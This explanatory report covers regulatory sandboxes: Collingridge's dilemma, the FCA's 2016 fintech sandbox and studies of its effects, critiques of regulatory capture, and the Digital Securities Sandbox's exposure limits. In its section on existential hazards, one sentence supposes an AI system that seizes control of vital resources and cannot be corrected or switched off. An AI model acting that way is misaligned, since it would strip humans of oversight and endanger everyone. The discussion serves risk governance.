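# Regulatory sandboxes for studying and reducing catastrophic risks from new technologies

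## What a sandbox is and what problem it addresses

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that lets selected participants test something new for a limited time, within agreed limits and under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority made the idea popular in 2016, and by 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 financial technology sandboxes in 57 countries. Governments have also set them up for energy, health care, transport and artificial intelligence (AI). The typical case is small in scale and involves a firm whose product fits the existing rules badly. Nobody is sure what will happen when people use the product, and the regulator wants to find out before it reaches the whole market.

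### Collingridge's dilemma

Sandboxes address a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described before they existed. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he started from the premise that to avoid the harm a technology may do, people have to know about the harm and be able to change the technology. He thought both conditions were rarely met at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a line that Evgeny Morozov quotes in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*. By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

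The car, which Collingridge studied, shows how this happens. Nobody could have learned much about smog from a few hundred early cars. Smog came once there were millions of them, and by then oil companies, carmakers and commuters all had reasons to resist change.

Regulators have done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (*UCLA Law Review*) reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes, mostly where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. A new engine still emits known chemicals, so a regulator can predict a good deal about its exhaust without understanding the engine. Control has been harder where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a loose set of capabilities without clear boundaries. Much of today's AI fits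 the last description. The article counts late regulation as a success only if it can catch up before there is a sudden collapse or an irreversible loss.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. He wanted decisions to be easy to correct, which meant keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

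A regulatory sandbox is one of these remedies. It allows limited early use of a technology so that regulators can learn about its effects while it is still easy to withdraw. This approach is imperfect because some effects appear only at scale. Five hundred people using a new payment app cannot start a run on the banks, so testing it with them will reveal little about whether five million could.

### Five ways to try out a payment app

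The word "sandbox" has several meanings, and people often use it for related tools too. To separate these uses, suppose a start-up has written a phone app that holds people's money and sends it to their friends instantly, in a country where anyone who holds customers' money needs a full licence.

The start-up's engineers will probably begin with a technical sandbox, an isolated computing environment where software can run without affecting anything outside it. They create fake accounts, fill them with fake money and look for bugs. If the app sends every payment twice, nobody loses real money. The engineers don't need permission for this, but they learn nothing about fraudsters or confused customers, because the tests involve neither.

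A testbed is a dedicated facility for technical trials, often with specialised equipment and staff that a small firm could not afford. The start-up might connect its app to a replica of the national payment network there and send thousands of transfers a second through it, perhaps with some recruited test users. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023), a staff guide to these tools, testbeds produce mainly technical evidence and usually have no link with regulation. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, warn that a testbed cannot support claims beyond the hardware, software, workload and timing used in the experiment.

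The start-up could instead contact an innovation office, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) defines as a function within a regulator that acts as a help desk for innovative firms. Its staff would explain which licence the app needs and perhaps how other firms obtained one, but they would not let the start-up take customers. The UNSGSA and CCAF's *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), for which a United Nations working group and the Cambridge centre drew on interviews with more than forty regulators and other experts, concluded that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised by sandbox tests more cheaply and without a live test. That evidence comes from finance, where the open question is often what a rule means, so it is weaker guidance for a technology whose physical effects nobody yet knows.

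Regulators use "pilot project" to mean a trial whose exact scope they set themselves, a narrower sense than the ordinary business one of any small first launch. If the regulator in the example already wondered whether identity checks were worth the trouble for transfers under £20, it would design a trial of dropping them and invite payment firms to join. The start-up could take part only on those terms. The European Commission finds that such projects are mostly in the energy sector, where Italy's regulator uses them heavily.

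In a regulatory sandbox, the start-up tests its own product with real customers. The regulator might let it sign up 500 people, each holding at most £200, for six months, in return for weekly data on complaints and failed payments. It might also grant a waiver, which is a promise not to apply a particular rule to the participant during the test. In this example, the waiver would cover the requirement for a full licence.

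Officials disagree about whether a sandbox must include an exemption from the rules. An annex to the *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) states that sandboxes include one, then adds in a note that some do not. The European Commission treats the exemption as optional and the involvement of a competent authority as necessary, and the Interoperable Europe Academy's training slides, *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), repeat this position. The Commission's view is more useful for dangerous technologies, where there may be no rule to waive and the regulator mainly needs to see what is going on.

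For AI, the most important distinction is between technical and regulatory sandboxes. A model can run in a technical sandbox without any regulator being involved, and a firm in a regulatory sandbox can run its product on the open internet. Legal supervision produces approvals, plans and reports, but Singh and colleagues caution that these are not technical proof that a system is safe.

### The five parts of a sandbox

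A reader can compare sandboxes for payments, AI, and biology by asking the same five questions about each: who may enter, how much the test may expose to harm, who monitors it, who can stop it, and how it ends.

Entry is usually competitive. According to the OECD toolkit, applicants should offer a real innovation with some benefit to consumers or society, identify a regulatory barrier, and have a test plan with success criteria and a strategy for reducing risk. The toolkit recommends sandboxes mainly for products at levels 7 to 9 on the nine-point scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity, which means working prototypes and finished products. The payment app qualifies easily. But by that stage a developer has made most of the important design choices, so the usual sandbox opens rather late in the sequence Collingridge described.

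An exposure limit is a ceiling on how many people, how much money or how much of a system a test may affect. For the app, it is 500 customers and £200 each. Since the risks of a test often become clear only after it starts, the OECD advises regulators to begin with narrow limits and relax them if the test goes well. Each relaxation needs a gate, a decision point at which the participant must show evidence before the ceiling rises. Without gates, the ceiling tends to rise on a schedule, such as from 500 customers in March to 5,000 in June, regardless of how the test has gone.

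Monitoring a test takes more work than it might seem. Someone has to collect baseline figures beforehand so that later figures can be compared with them, and someone at the regulator has to read what comes in. The OECD wants closer monitoring where the risk is higher or the technology is newer, and it wants participants to share raw data where they can, as well as their own reports. In the example, the log of failed payments is much more useful than a summary from the start-up that customers are happy.

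The participant and the regulator should agree before the test which incidents will end it and how. The OECD would also let any party leave at any time. That is fair to a small firm that has run out of money, but it also lets a firm leave as soon as the results look bad. Most of the safety of financial sandboxes comes from being able to undo a test's effects after stopping it. For example, a regulator can freeze a payment app and restore every customer's balance within days.

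Sandboxes have a time limit, anywhere from eight weeks to several years. The participant may then receive approval under existing rules, approval with changes to the product or the rules, or a ban. Even a test that ran to plan can lead to a ban if it showed that the product does more harm than good. An exit report records what the participants did and learned. The OECD observes that tests seldom lead directly to new regulation; they tend to change a regulator's guidance and advice.

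### Two purposes that pull apart

Governments usually set up sandboxes for two purposes. One is to help innovators reach the market. The other is regulatory learning, which is what the regulator, rather than the participant, finds out from a test and uses to change rules. In its policy for federal departments, for example, the Government of Canada (2025) expects sandboxes to foster competitiveness and economic growth and to supply evidence for better regulation. For technologies that might do serious harm, the most valuable part of regulatory learning is finding out about hazards.

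A single test can often help a firm bring its product to market and teach the regulator something useful. If a start-up's payment app works well, the start-up gets its licence and the regulator learns that an old rule was pointless. The two aims conflict when something goes wrong, or when the regulator wants to find out whether it could. A regulator studying fraud would like to hire people to attack the app during the test, while the start-up would prefer six months without incidents and a good result to show investors. If the attackers succeed and the app never launches, the test has taught the regulator a lot but failed to get the product to market.

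The two purposes also conflict over secrecy. The OECD notes that regulators and participants normally draw up test plans in strict confidence. This protects the firm's ideas, but other regulators can learn only from what somebody publishes. Safeguards raise a similar difficulty. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* cites Korea, which has run many sandboxes, as a warning that very strict requirements can keep firms away, especially small ones. A regulator that needs applicants therefore has a reason to loosen its conditions, and firms have less reason to apply the more they have to hide.

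If officials judge a sandbox by how many firms it helps, it is vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has argued against sandboxes because it says promoting innovation is not part of its mandate. In *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, the legal scholar Ruschemeier (2025) argues that the public expense can be justified, but only if the authorities take effective regulation seriously. In her view, European lawmakers increasingly favored faster market access as they drafted the EU's AI Act.

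She would also bar the major technology companies from sandboxes to give smaller rivals the advantage. This makes sense as competition policy, but it looks like a mistake if the aim is to learn about the worst hazards. Large companies build many of the most capable AI systems, and a regulator that kept them out couldn't study those systems in the sandbox.

### Hazards that allow no second attempt

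An existential-scale hazard is an event that could kill most of humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. An engineered virus that spread as easily as measles and killed most of the people it infected would be one. So would an AI system that took control of the resources people depend on and that nobody could correct or switch off. The definition also covers outcomes that people survive, such as a worldwide dictatorship with surveillance so complete that no later generation could overthrow it.

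The threshold for an existential catastrophe is very high. The Chernobyl reactor fire of 1986 killed roughly 35 people in the short term, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* projects about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. That disaster came nowhere near existential scale.

The OECD asks regulators to define the highest level of risk they will accept before a sandbox opens. If the payment app start-up loses all its customers' money, the damage is 500 × £200, or £100,000, and the regulator can make the firm deposit that sum in advance. This calculation works because one customer's loss doesn't spread to others and can be repaid. Neither condition holds for the virus. A test with one infected volunteer limits exposure to one person only while the virus stays inside the building. If it escapes, no deposit could cover the harm, and there may be nobody left to compensate. Every ordinary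 sandbox relies on trial and error, which works only if people survive the errors and can learn from them.

Nuclear power and civil aviation give some reason not to rule out using sandboxes, which were built for small, compensable harms, on hazards that allow no second attempt. Regulators and operators in both industries had to guard against accidents they could never have staged on purpose. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes much of their success to layers of backup, a fairly small number of competent operators, and experience with minor failures that improved their understanding of major ones. But learning from minor failures requires that they resemble the major one and happen before it, which may not be the case for an existential-scale hazard.

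## The British financial sandbox of 2016

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of financial firms in Britain, and one of its objectives is to promote competition in consumers' interests. In October 2014 it launched Project Innovate, a service that helps firms with unusual products navigate the rules. The Treasury, following recommendations from the Government Office for Science, then asked whether such firms could try their products on real customers before taking on the usual regulatory duties. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), published that November, concluded that a sandbox was feasible and could open in spring 2016.

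The FCA's case for the sandbox was mostly about time and money. It argued that firms unsure how the rules applied to them took longer to launch, struggled to raise funds, and sometimes gave up before testing anything. Its figures came from medicine. A study of medical technology suggested that regulatory uncertainty could lengthen the time to market by about a third, and a report on drug development suggested that it could cut valuations by about 15%. The FCA also expected to build customer protections into new products before the products reached the mass market.

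The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had limited freedom to relax rules for firms in its sandbox, because much of British financial law then came from the European Union and the FCA could not waive it. Officials considered exempting test firms from needing a licence, which British law calls authorisation, but concluded that EU law left too little room. Firms would still need a licence, though it could be a more limited one. The sandbox opened for applications in May 2016, and the FCA announced the first group of firms that November.

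### A bicycle insurer's test

Laka sells bicycle insurance that customers pay for at the end of the month instead of the beginning. The price depends on the cost of that month's claims, so customers pay less when there are few thefts. The FCA describes Laka's time in the sandbox in *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), and its other documents set out the procedure that every participant followed.

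An applicant had to offer a new service within British finance with an identifiable benefit to consumers. The firm also had to need a live test and be ready to run one. At first, it was unclear which regulated activities Laka's unconventional insurance involved. The FCA gave Laka an informal steer, a quick, non-binding first opinion that a firm relies on at its own risk.

The FCA ran the sandbox in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year. Over the first two cohorts, it accepted 50 of 146 applications, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Nine of the 50 never ran a test, in some cases because they could not find a partner they needed. Each accepted firm got a case officer, who helped design the test, brought in specialists from elsewhere in the FCA and explained the paperwork.

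Laka then applied for a restricted authorisation. Such a firm still had to meet the FCA's ordinary licensing conditions, but the FCA judged it against the small business it would run during the test, not the large one it hoped to run later. The licence contained legally binding limits, which could cover the number or type of customers. This made the exposure limit enforceable, because a firm that signed up too many people would breach its licence.

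The FCA could also waive a rule, give guidance to a firm on how a rule applied to it, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action over the test. It could waive a rule only if the rule was unduly burdensome or would not serve its purpose, and if doing so would not harm the FCA's objectives. In practice, the FCA mostly used restricted authorisation, which scaled the licence down to fit the test, and it set aside relatively few rules.

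The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* call for a strict limit on the size of a test, a normal length of three to six months, and enough customers to produce statistically useful results. The size limit and the need for useful results conflict when a failure is rare, because a smaller test exposes fewer customers to harm but is also less likely to reveal the failure. Suppose one customer in a thousand would suffer a serious fault in a product. A test with 300 customers has about a 74% chance of missing the fault (0.999 to the power of 300).

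Laka's main safeguard was a cap on the monthly premium, so customers knew the most they could owe even in a month with many thefts. Under the FCA's standards, ordinary consumers should not bear the risks of a test. They kept the right to complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes, and they could turn to the national compensation scheme if the firm failed. Only sophisticated customers could agree to limit their claims.

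The FCA had considered asking all customers for informed consent, as doctors do in clinical trials. But it worried that some people would not understand what they were giving up, and that people who knew they were in a test would behave differently. Cautious customers would also drop out, leaving a group that no longer resembled the market.

Every firm also needed an exit plan, so that it could close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm in the first two cohorts used its plan because hardly anyone wanted the product. At the end of the test, each firm wrote an exit report, which the FCA reviewed. The firm then decided whether to go on, but it could not grow beyond the test until the FCA lifted the restrictions on its licence. The FCA lifted them for Laka, which now sells its insurance on a larger scale.

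### What the first tests found

Some tests revealed facts that nobody could have learned from an application. One firm sent money from Britain to South Africa by turning pounds into a digital currency and then into rand. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the fastest took about two minutes. The firm's rates beat those of all the competitors it checked. But the FCA also saw that, at a larger scale, the currency's value might swing during the transfer, exchanges might be unavailable, and there might be too few buyers.

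HSBC, a large bank, tested a savings app with the start-up Pariti. The FCA's behavioural economists helped plan the trial so that the results would be statistically significant. The FCA reports that customers who used the app's automatic savings rules saved around 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. Most small product launches lack such a comparison group.

Several sandbox participants could not open a bank account, and firms that used digital currencies or wanted to become payment institutions had particular trouble. Some participants had to change their tests as a result. The FCA already knew that banks were turning away whole categories of customer, but in the sandbox it saw refusals as they happened and found that individual banks were applying their own criteria inconsistently.

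The regulator did learn from these examples, but mostly about whether products work and what obstacles firms face. The sandbox was poorly placed to reveal severe failures because it limited harm partly by excluding the activities that could cause the most. Firms that wanted to underwrite insurance or run a trading venue generally could not meet the capital and other requirements even for a small test, so would-be insurers had to work as intermediaries for an established company. The FCA had also said from the start that tests must be too small to endanger the financial system.

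### Did the sandbox help the firms?

Four economists, three of them at the Bank for International Settlements, tested whether the sandbox gave firms the better access to finance that the FCA had promised. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) covers the first five cohorts, which entered between November 2016 and April 2019. Over that period the FCA admitted 118 of the 375 firms that applied. The economists looked up the firms' investment deals in PitchBook, a commercial database. After they removed large companies and firms with incomplete records, 56 of the 118 admitted firms remained for the main analysis.

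Their method uses the fact that firms entered at different times. In 2017, for instance, some of the 56 had already entered and others would not enter until 2018 or 2019. The FCA eventually accepted both groups, so the later entrants make a better comparison than start-ups in general. Leaving out some control variables, the economists estimated this equation for each firm in each quarter:

log(1 + capital raised) = β × entered + firm effect + quarter effect + error

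"Entered" is 0 before a firm joins the sandbox and 1 afterwards. The firm effect controls for anything permanent about a firm, such as a talented founder. The quarter effect controls for anything that affected all firms at once, such as a boom in financial technology. β is the remaining change in a firm's fundraising after entry, compared with firms that had not yet entered.

Cornelli and colleagues estimated β at about 0.15, which they interpret as a 15% increase in capital raised, worth about $700,000 for the average deal. The chance that a firm would raise any capital in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about 50% relative to the average chance of 6.1%. Most of the gain came in the first year, and it had faded after about two years.

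The 15% is the less reliable of the two figures. The firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and since zero has no logarithm, the economists added one to every amount. With so many zeros, β can only loosely be read as a percentage, and it would change if they measured the money in different units. However, they got similar results from two statistical models designed for data with many zeros. The estimate for the chance of raising any capital avoids the problem because it depends only on whether a firm raised money.

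They also compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 that never entered, matching them on age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive. The increase in capital was again about 15%. Around 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of the others. Sandbox firms also became more likely to gain a patent after entry, although patents remained rare.

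Young and small firms gained most from the sandbox, and investors from abroad or new to a firm increased their funding more than others did. These investors would know least about a firm and benefit most from a regulator's reassurance. The gain was roughly half as large where the chief executive already had a background in financial law, which suggests that the case officers' advice helped. But Cornelli and colleagues accept that investors may also have treated admission as a sign of the regulator's approval.

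None of this evidence comes from a randomised experiment. The FCA chose firms that it thought innovative and ready to test, and such firms might have raised money anyway. Comparing them with later entrants controls for lasting differences between firms, but it doesn't fully account for when each firm entered. Suppose a firm finishes its product in the spring, enters the sandbox in the summer and goes to investors in the autumn. Its funding will jump after entry even if the sandbox did nothing, because finishing the product led to both the entry and the funding. A firm might also delay its fundraising until it could tell investors that the FCA had accepted it.

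Cornelli and colleagues looked for signs of this. Firms were not already raising more money in the quarters before they entered, and most of the characteristics they could observe had little connection with the date of entry. Both checks are reassuring, but neither would detect a product that happened to become ready just as the firm entered the sandbox. The best comparison would be with applicants that the FCA narrowly turned down, but it does not publish their names. Its figures show that 76% of the firms that tested in the first cohort were still active about two years later, against 57% of the rejected applicants. The FCA had rejected those applicants for a reason, though, so the gap partly reflects how it chose firms.

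In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) tried to separate the effect of the FCA's choice of firms from the effect of taking part. They paired each sandbox firm with a randomly chosen start-up of the same age in the same industry. Sandbox firms should look better than their pairs both before and after entry if the FCA only picked good firms, but should improve after entry if the sandbox itself helped.

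Sandbox firms had about 22 employees on average, twice as many as their counterparts, and were more likely to raise money. But neither their size nor their fundraising changed significantly after they entered the sandbox. They raised capital in about 20% of quarters before entry and 16% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance.

This contradicts the main result of Cornelli and colleagues, and the data are not sufficient to show who is right. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from how the two teams handled firms' characteristics. Cornelli's team let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive, while Hellmann's team held such characteristics constant. Their fundraising comparison used only 38 sandbox firms. With samples this small, whether an effect appears can depend on which reasonable method is used.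 The evidence seems sufficient to conclude that the FCA picked promising firms, but how much it then helped them is much less certain.

Hellmann and colleagues found better evidence of a benefit to firms outside the sandbox. When a firm entered, more start-ups tended to form in its industry two or three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. The proposed explanation is that other firms imitate the entrant, because once the FCA accepts one firm's way of meeting a rule, rivals can expect it to accept the same from them. For example, the first regulated crowdfunding platform in Britain agreed with the FCA that investors could certify their own knowledge through online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could plan to do the same.

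A fashionable industry might also have more firms entering the sandbox and more start-ups at about the same time, without either causing the other. The study adjusts for lasting differences between industries and for events that affect all of them together, but a boom in one industry over a couple of years could still bias its results. And if imitation is the right explanation, the value came from the FCA's decision about what a rule allowed, which a regulator can publish for everyone.

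### Allen's case against the sandbox

Both studies count money, firms and patents. The law professor Hilary Allen (2025) objects in *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* that such evidence shows how sandboxes help the firms inside them but not whether regulation improved or the public gained. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not necessarily mean that sandboxes improve welfare, and that it was too early to measure the effects on consumers or financial stability.

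The FCA's own early measures have the same slant. In 2017 it counted as successes that around 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first cohort were moving towards a wider launch and that at least 40% had received investment. A firm that abandoned its product after discovering a serious flaw would have lowered both figures.

Allen also argues that regulators learn from an unrepresentative sample. Participation is voluntary, and firms have no reason to apply if they designed their products to comply with existing law or claim that the law doesn't cover them. The most reckless firms in an industry are therefore unlikely to apply. Regulators then choose among the applicants, often using loose criteria.

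She adds that regulators can learn about new technology by talking to start-ups informally, without loosening any rules. This is persuasive for some questions. The FCA could have learned about the refused bank accounts that way, but not how much Pariti's app would increase people's savings, since that depended on what customers did with their own money.

Allen's most serious charge is that sandboxes increase the risk of cognitive capture, in which a regulator that gets most of its information from an industry comes to see the world as the industry does. This can happen without bribes or promises of jobs, and the risk grows when the technology is complicated and the regulator's staff cannot easily check what they hear. In a sandbox, the regulator has also picked particular firms, invested its time in them and taken some responsibility for how they do. Allen thinks this makes it their "cheerleader",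 a word she takes from the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern.

A regulator that wants its own firms to succeed may also be slow to tell other agencies about those firms' problems. Allen compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators failed to discuss risks that cut across their separate areas.

The FCA has a good deal of evidence that it took customers' safety seriously. Firms that gave automated financial advice had to have qualified advisers check it. In one test, customers received their advice at once but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable. A firm that promised to sell people's homes within 90 days, or else lend them 95% of the value, had to hold extra capital in case the sales fell through. Many firms that moved money through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. The FCA reports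 that every test followed its standard safeguards.

Some firms in the sandbox had duties that their competitors outside it did not, so the sandbox was not simply an exemption from the rules. The FCA's 2017 report is stronger evidence for this than for the safeguards having worked, because the FCA designed the safeguards and the report describes them without measuring their effects. The report gives three signs of successful consumer protection: tests followed the standard safeguards, firms and the FCA developed extra ones, and one firm used its exit plan. Figures on complaints or customers' losses would have been better evidence.

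Allen gives good reasons to expect regulatory capture but does not show that it happened at the FCA. The British design created conditions for capture, since the same regulator chose the firms, helped plan their tests, supervised them and then cited their success as its own. An outside reviewer with access to the final reports could check whether the FCA had treated any firm too leniently.

Allen's article also extends the argument to AI, though parts of this discussion are now dated. She doubts that generative AI will prove useful enough to justify relaxing any rules for it, and cites chatbots that recommended glue on pizza or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". AI systems have improved greatly since then, but her points about volunteers and capture don't depend on those doubts. A regulator has more to lose from both problems when the technology is more capable.

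### A sandbox that firms could not leave

The best evidence of regulators becoming trapped comes from Canada. Provincial securities regulators there used sandboxes to admit cryptocurrency trading platforms, with special terms in place of some ordinary rules. The law professor Douglas Sarro, whose work Allen draws on at length, studied what followed. The platforms were supposed to leave the sandbox and comply with the law in full, but they still couldn't when the time came.

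The regulators could keep the exemptions or enforce the rules, which would in effect have closed the businesses. They kept the exemptions and continued to supervise the platforms with sandbox tools long after the firms had officially left the sandbox. By then the platforms had customers and employees who would have suffered from a closure. Sarro also notes that closing the platforms might have undermined the regulators' efforts to look friendly to innovation.

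This is Collingridge's dilemma, arising in a tool meant to avoid it. The time limit was meant to keep the decision reversible, but the businesses grew during the test until reversing it became painful. A small exposure limit would have helped, as would deciding in advance what happens to a firm that still cannot comply when the test ends. Without that decision, the regulator has to choose between keeping the firm and enforcing the rule when the firm has the most supporters.

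Sarro also found that the regulators did not generally anticipate new risks from watching the platforms. They tended to act when a risk resembled one they already knew from ordinary securities trading, or after customers had suffered enough harm to make the regulators' inaction embarrassing. Running a sandbox had put them close to the technology but had not made them look for unfamiliar ways it might fail. We cannot conclude from one country's experience with one kind of business that sandboxes usually go this way, and cryptocurrency platforms may be an especially hard case, since Allen believes that many of them profit by avoiding rules that bind others. How much of this applies to catastrophic hazards depends on the sandbox's design, but it is unwise to start a test of any hazard without agreeing on how it will end.

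### What it costs, and what happens at the border

Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time. Allen notes that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for the 2019 report by UNSGSA and CCAF said they had significantly underestimated what it would take to develop and run their sandboxes. Firms value a sandbox largely for the individual attention they get from staff, so a regulator that cuts back on it to save money will probably disappoint the firms and learn less.

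When UNSGSA announced the report, it led with the conclusion that sandboxes are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for promoting financial inclusion, which means getting useful financial services to people who lack them. The report was about that goal, though people sometimes repeat the phrase as a verdict on sandboxes in general.

Tests are much harder to run across borders. The FCA proposed a "global sandbox" in 2018, and in January 2019 it and 28 other organisations launched the Global Financial Innovation Network to let firms test products in several countries at once. The network opened applications for its first full cohort in October 2020 and received 38. Only nine passed the assessment, and two reached a live test.

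A firm had to satisfy the entry conditions of every country where it wanted to test, so a refusal by one country could prevent the test from going ahead as planned. The 23 participating regulators appointed lead regulators to coordinate the applications, and the network found that this placed a heavy burden on the lead regulators. Allen reports that no further cohort had followed by 2025. She thinks countries would need to bring their rules closer together before such tests became practical. She sees competition between countries as an obstacle, because governments often set up sandboxes to show that their country is more welcoming to innovators than its neighbours, and they would lose that advantage if every country offered the same terms.

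Sandboxes in small places have too few participants. Arizona's state sandbox for financial technology had one participant when Allen wrote, and thirteen former ones from the previous five years. With so few tests to compare, a regulator will find it hard to tell whether a failure came from the technology or from the one firm that tried it.

### From payments to AI

The FCA still runs its sandbox, and since 2021 firms have been able to apply at any time instead of waiting for a cohort. The FCA and the Bank of England also run the Digital Securities Sandbox, which uses limits to protect the financial system as a whole. The FCA's newer services concern AI.

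The first is the Supercharged Sandbox, which the FCA announced in June 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia. It gives firms computing power, data and software for early experiments with AI, before any customer is involved. Despite its name, it is mainly a technical sandbox. The FCA had suggested something similar in 2015, a shared "virtual sandbox" in which firms could try ideas on public or donated data, but it wanted the industry to build that one.

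The second, AI Live Testing, is for firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers and want the FCA's help judging whether that is safe. The FCA named the first participants in December 2025, including the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and planned for a second group to begin in April 2026. Through the service, the FCA can watch how a bank uses AI and what happens to its customers. It learns less about the underlying model, which often comes from a developer that the FCA does not supervise.

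## The Digital Securities Sandbox: limits set to protect the financial system

Unlike the 2016 sandbox, the Digital Securities Sandbox is open to firms whose failure could disrupt many others. Since September 2024, the FCA and the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, have let companies use it to test new systems for issuing, trading and settling securities, which are tradable claims such as shares and bonds. The bonds and money are real, so the regulators had to decide how large a system could grow before its failure would hurt people who had never dealt with it. This makes the sandbox the closest precedent in finance for trials that could harm people outside them.

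### How a settlement failure spreads

Settlement is the step in a trade when the buyer of a security receives it and the seller receives the money. Suppose a pension fund agrees to sell £50 million of gilts, which are British government bonds, to an insurer. To settle the trade, a central securities depository, which keeps the definitive record of who owns which securities, has to move the gilts from the pension fund's account to the insurer's, while £50 million moves from the insurer to the pension fund.

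Suppose the depository breaks down on Tuesday. The pension fund had promised the £50 million to its bank that afternoon, so it has to borrow or sell something else quickly, and if it can't, the bank may run short too. Banks also borrow cash overnight against gilts, and they can't hand over gilts held in the depository while it is down. A corrupted record would be worse than a delay, because lenders will refuse a bond as security for a loan if they can't tell who owns it. Hundreds of firms may use the same depository, and they would all have this problem on the same day.

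Most of the new systems use a distributed ledger, a database that several parties share, each keeping its own copy. A bond on such a ledger is a digital token, and a program can exchange the token and the payment in a single step. The regulators hope this will replace slow and often manual work. But some ledger systems may not meet the requirements of British law, such as the rule that firms must record many traded securities in "book-entry form". A 2023 act let the Treasury modify such laws inside a sandbox, a power that the FCA lacked in 2016. The modified rules also let one company run both a trading venue and the depository that serves it.

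In the policy statement that opened the sandbox, the Bank of England and the FCA told users to expect a higher risk of failure and disruption than they would face outside. They were prepared for a depository to fail, provided the damage stayed small. They expected to contain any wider disruption as long as depositories stayed within their limits and controlled the risks created by their links to other firms.

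### What a firm must show at each gate

The Bank of England's *Guidance on the operation of the Digital Securities Sandbox* (2024) sets out five stages with four gates between them. At the first gate, the regulators decide whether a firm may enter. The firm must be established in Britain and plan to run a depository, with or without a trading venue. It generally has to show that existing rules prevent its business from working as intended, and the regulators check its record for past misconduct. Few sandboxes admit firms mainly so that the regulator can learn from them, but here the regulators may admit a firm whose plans are already lawful if they want to observe the activity as it develops.

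A firm that passes the first gate enters a stage with no live business and an exposure limit of zero. It can run its system on dummy securities, talk to supervisors and prepare its case for the second gate. Testing is optional, and the Bank will accept other evidence that a firm is ready.

At the second gate, the Bank decides whether the firm may operate a live depository, and aims to do so within four months. The FCA decides separately on permission to run a trading venue. The firm has to declare that it complies with the Bank's rules and explain how. The Bank then concentrates its own checks on four questions:

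- Can the firm's technology and management keep it within its limits?
- Could a cyberattack on the firm spread to its users or to other parts of the system?
- Could clients lose assets through theft, corrupted data or poor separation of accounts?
- Does the firm have a believable plan for closing down and returning what it holds?

The Bank can accept the firm, ask for more information or reject it. A rejected firm can try again, but if its third resubmission still falls well short, the Bank will consider removing it from the sandbox.

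Much of the evidence at this gate is what the firm reports about itself. The Bank demands less proof than it would from an ordinary depository because it expects the limits to contain most of the risk to the financial system. This is reasonable only if the limits are set correctly and firms keep to them.

For the third gate, the Bank planned to write tougher rules on governance and risk management and to open fixed windows in which depositories could apply for higher limits. It would then accept an application, accept it on condition that the firm made improvements, or leave the firm's limits unchanged. A firm that passes the fourth gate leaves the sandbox with full authorisation and no limits, under a permanent regime that does not exist yet.

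The Bank changed the plan on 7 December 2026. According to Financial News' *Bank of England sets mid-2028 target for permanent tokenised settlement regime* (2026), it will drop the third gate's rulebook and the fixed windows, and the regulators will publish a document on scaling up in the second half of 2027. By the end of that year, a new "authorisation launchpad" should let firms operate without limits in key markets if they meet standards equivalent to those expected under the permanent regime. The regulators do not plan to settle their final approach to that regime until mid-2028, so some firms may be operating without limits before the permanent standards are final.

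### How the Bank sets the limits

The main limits apply to the value of the securities recorded in a depository at any one time, regardless of how often they change hands. When a bond matures, the depository can use the space for another one. The Bank gives each firm a limit and also caps the sandbox as a whole. These were the figures in its guidance as updated in March 2025:

| Type of security | One firm, on going live | Whole sandbox |
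|---|---|---|
| Gilts | £600 million, up to £1.25 billion on request | £8 billion to £13.1 billion |
| Sterling corporate bonds | £900 million, up to £1.5 billion on request | £17 billion to £28 billion |
| Corporate bonds in other currencies | Equivalent of £1.8 billion, up to £3 billion on request | No overall limit |
| Asset-backed securities | £600 million, upper end not yet set | £8 billion to £16 billion |
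| Short-term company and bank debt | £300 million, upper end not yet set | £4.4 billion to £8.8 billion |
| Shares in the FTSE 350, an index of large listed companies | Set case by case | 6% of each company's shares |

The Bank first sets a range for how much of each market the sandbox may hold, then divides the lower figure among the firms that want to take part. It can later move towards the upper figure, depending on the risks it observes, how robust the firms prove to be and how many pass the second gate.

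The Bank of England's *Digital Securities Sandbox (DSS)*, a public overview, describes the limits as carefully calibrated from an analysis of each market. The guidance lists the relevant factors but gives no calculation showing why they lead to £8 billion rather than £4 billion or £20 billion. Readers therefore can't check from it how much damage the Bank thought the system could bear. The gilt market is worth well over £2 trillion, so even the upper figure is less than 1% of it.

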